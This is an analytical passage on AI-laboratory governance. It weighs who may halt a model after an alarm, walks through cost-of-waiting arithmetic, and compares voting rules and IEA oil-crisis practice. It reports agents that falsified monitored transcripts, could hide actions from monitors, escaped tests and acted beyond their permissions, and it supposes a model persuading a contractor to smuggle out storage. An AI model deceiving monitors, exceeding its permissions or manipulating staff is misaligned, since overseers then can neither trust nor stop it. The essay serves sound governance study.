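Such monitoring may be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. In October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

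### What it costs to wait

Once an alarm has sounded, the laboratory can stop the model at once or let it run until the board has met. A simple model, with invented figures, compares the two. Stopping at once is better if

p × L × T > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the chance that the alarm is real, L is the harm per hour, T is the number of hours until the board decides, and C is the cost of a false stop. The left side is the expected harm from waiting, and the right side is the expected cost of a false stop. Harm and cost must be in the same unit, such as millions of euros.

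If an alarm has a 10 per cent chance of being real, a real emergency does harm of 1 per hour and a false stop does harm of 2, the right side is 0.9 × 2, or 1.8.

| Board's delay | Harm per hour | Expected harm from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 1 | 4.8 | Stop at once |
| 18 hours | 1 | 1.8 | Equal |
| 3 hours | 1 | 0.3 | Wait |
| 3 hours | 10 | 3.0 | Stop at once |

If the board takes 48 hours to respond and the harm is 1 unit per hour, stopping at once is worthwhile when the alarm has more than a 4 per cent chance of being real. If the board takes three hours, the chance has to be above 40 per cent. A fast board therefore greatly reduces the number of alarms on which anyone should act alone, but it still leaves those that are very credible or involve very rapid harm.

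The formula assumes that harm accumulates at a steady rate, but a thief copying a model does most of the damage at the moment the copy is complete. It also assumes that a stop ends the harm and causes none of its own, and that the board makes the right decision when it meets. It leaves out any harm done before the alarm, which is when all the harm in the Medicare case occurred.

The cost of a false stop may also depend on how fast the board is. If the stop lasts only until the board meets and costs c per hour, then C equals c × T. T then cancels from both sides, which leaves p × L > (1 − p) × c, so the board's speed no longer affects whether to stop first.

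In the example, a loss of 2 over 48 hours is about 0.04 per hour. Stopping at once is then better with either board, but the expected gain is 3.0 with the slow board and only about 0.19 with the fast one. Real stops probably fall in between, because restarting a large training run causes some loss even after a short interruption.

This suggests a better version of the argument against emergency powers. With ten such alarms a year, the power to stop at once would be worth about 30 with a 48-hour board and at most about 1.9 with a three-hour board. The power would still be useful with the faster board, but founders who expect a director to misuse it might reasonably decide that the benefit is too small to justify the risk.

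### Where the comparison with oil breaks down

Oil stocks give governments time to decide. When IEA members took eleven days to agree on a release in March 2026, their refineries could still use oil in tanks and on tankers that had left the Gulf before the war. An AI laboratory has no comparable reserve to rely on while it decides, and it cannot recover a model once someone has copied it.

Limiting how fast data can leave the laboratory could slow some kinds of harm, however. If a model's files come to 2 terabytes and the laboratory's outside connections can carry at most 50 gigabytes an hour, copying the files out takes at least 40 hours, which leaves plenty of time for a board that can meet in three. But the limit does nothing against an agent that needs to send very little data. In the September incident, the agent sent an outside chatbot 18 questions after its first successful test, far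 too little traffic for such a limit to slow.

The IEA's Executive Director has no oil to release, but a laboratory's director supervises the people who run the machines and can have a model stopped even when the rules don't allow it. If the rules don't give the director that authority, a director who sees serious harm must either break them or let the harm continue. The director could also tell staff to ignore an order from the board, so the board would need a way to stop a model without the director's cooperation.

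The IEA has never tested whether a group can manage without unilateral powers, because its members, above all the United States, kept theirs. The speed of the IEA's collective decisions is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if nobody could act first.

An emergency power limited to pausing a model would be less drastic than a power to order oil releases, and so easier to accept. A laboratory can usually restart a paused model, whereas a government that releases oil has to buy more to refill its tanks. A power to delete a model or lend it to someone else would not have this advantage.

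### Three ways to assign the power to stop

A laboratory could let only its board halt work. The best argument for this is that OpenAI had the authority to stop its own tests in June and July, and this did not prevent the attack. A director could also use the power to halt work to delay a project that benefits one member, or to put pressure on the board in a budget dispute.

But a three-hour board would be hard to run. In 2005 IEA governments needed about ten hours to agree on a release, even though the emergency was of a familiar kind and the procedure was standard. To decide in three hours, a laboratory would need delegates permanently on duty who could vote without consulting their capitals, so the founders would be trusting a small group of delegates instead of one director.

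Taken literally, the rule would also forbid what OpenAI's staff did on 20 July and 20 September, when they stopped dangerous work on their own. Board-level oversight came later. In July, OpenAI planned to finish its own review before taking the incident to its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety for the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Alternatively, the founders could give the director an interim power to halt. They could limit it to pausing models and cutting connections, require the director to notify every member immediately, and let the halt lapse after 48 hours unless the board confirms it. The director could not delete, deploy or restart anything, or renew a halt on the same facts.

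Letting the director decide alone would cover emergencies that nobody had foreseen, which is its main advantage over written triggers. It would also give confused staff one person to ask, which might have helped on 20 September. But the director may judge badly. The staff who wrongly let the test continue on 27 June knew more about it than a director would have learned from a short phone call.

Standing orders remove much of this judgement. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes one that OpenAI adopted after the July attack. If the safety, security and research teams receive a severe alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they must pause the training run or test. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responds to the alert.

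The rule makes doubt a reason to stop, and it works at night without giving one person much power. On 27 June staff let the test run even after confirming that the activity was real. A similar rule would have required them to pause the test after that alert, two weeks before the attack. The effect would have depended on what happened next, though, because in July OpenAI restarted its tests after two days and the agents soon found another way out. A standing order should therefore also state who may approve a restart, a decision that can usually wait for the board.

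Standing orders still depend on clear rules and working equipment. The automatic stop failed in September. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol took two actions outside its permission in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet, and OpenAI says the institute considers this a possible cause. Staff cannot easily apply an order about forbidden behaviour if nobody has written down what is forbidden.

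### A breach at night

Suppose an alarm at 2 a.m. shows that someone has started copying the laboratory's most capable model. Under a 30-minute standing order, staff cut the connection by 2.30. If they have to wake and brief the director first, the order might come at 2.45, whereas the board would not vote until 5.

If copying takes four hours and an incomplete copy is useless, all three are in time. If it takes two hours, the board is an hour late. With the 40-hour limit on copying, even a consultation as slow as the IEA's in 2005 would be fast enough. The board is fast enough if its delay is shorter than the time until the damage becomes permanent, and the laboratory can change both.

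For a foreseeable theft like this, the standing order is clearly the best choice, and the director has nothing to add. But suppose a technician discovers that the model has persuaded a contractor to carry a storage device out of the building. No forbidden connection has appeared and no monitor has failed, so none of the standing orders applies. Someone has to decide within minutes whether to lock the doors and pause the model.

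The founders could give the same limited power to a duty officer on each shift instead of the director, since the officer would be awake and close to the machines. They could also require a second person to agree, which would make misuse harder but might delay action by five minutes. Someone would still need an interim power in such a case, even with a fast board, but it can be much smaller than general emergency authority for the director.

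### Evidence that builds over weeks

Other dangers develop too slowly for emergency powers to help much. Staff who suspect that a model has learned to hide its misconduct may collect small pieces of evidence for a month without any single event that would activate a standing order. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR expects a full investigation of an agent's misbehaviour could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

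A 48-hour halt would lapse long before the investigation ended. If the director could renew it repeatedly, the temporary power would become permanent. The board should decide this case, since a delay of a few days makes little difference and its members can weigh the evidence against the drawbacks of a long pause.

The board might keep waiting for better evidence, as IEA governments did over Libya in 2011. It could guard against this by setting a deadline in advance, for example by deciding that training will stop after 14 days unless a majority votes that the investigators' findings justify continuing. Training would then pause if the investigation was inconclusive.

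The director should be able to convene the board, but others should be able to as well, because a director under pressure to finish a model has a reason to describe worrying evidence as preliminary. The IEP Agreement lets any member ask the secretariat for a finding and then force a meeting. A laboratory could give the same right to each board member and to the head of its safety team.

### A crisis caused by a member state

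The hardest case is a member state whose intelligence service is copying the model, or whose government insists that training continue after the other members want to stop. Governments do differ this much. Condon reports that in the week OpenAI paused its training, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China. If a laboratory's main data centre were in a country with such a policy, the board could come into conflict with that country's government.

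The voting rule matters most in this case. Suppose a board of nine members, each with one vote, has to decide on a stop that staff have already made.

| Votes in time for the deadline | Unanimity | Majority of all members | Stop continues unless six object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 for the stop, 1 against | Stop ends | Stop continues | Stop continues |
| 4 for, 1 against, 4 out of reach | Stop ends | Stop ends | Stop continues |
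| 4 for, 5 against | Stop ends | Stop ends | Stop continues |

Unanimity is the worst rule here, because the state that caused the crisis can end the stop by itself, and the others, unlike IEA members, cannot act separately. A majority rule prevents a single offender from doing this, but it fails when too many members cannot be reached. Confirmation by default, as in the treaty trigger, solves that problem, but it keeps a stop in force even when five of the nine members believe the alarm was false.

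The laboratory could combine the last two rules. A stop would continue for the first 48 hours unless six members objected, and after that only if five voted to extend it. The board should be able to reach almost every member within those 48 hours.

That combination suits stops under a standing order, because the board has already approved the reason for them. It is riskier for stops the director chooses. Suppose the largest contributor persuades the director to halt a project that mainly benefits a rival member. Under confirmation by default, the rival would have to find six votes within two days. If the director's own stops instead needed five votes at the board's first meeting to continue, the contributor and the director would have to find the votes.

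No voting rule can make a host government obey. The government could order the staff to restart the model, or send police to take over the building. The founders could reduce this risk by spreading the equipment across several countries and designing the model to run only when every site takes part. Any host could then stop the model, even if another host wanted it to continue. But this power would be much stronger than the director's would have been, and a government could also use it in a dispute over money.
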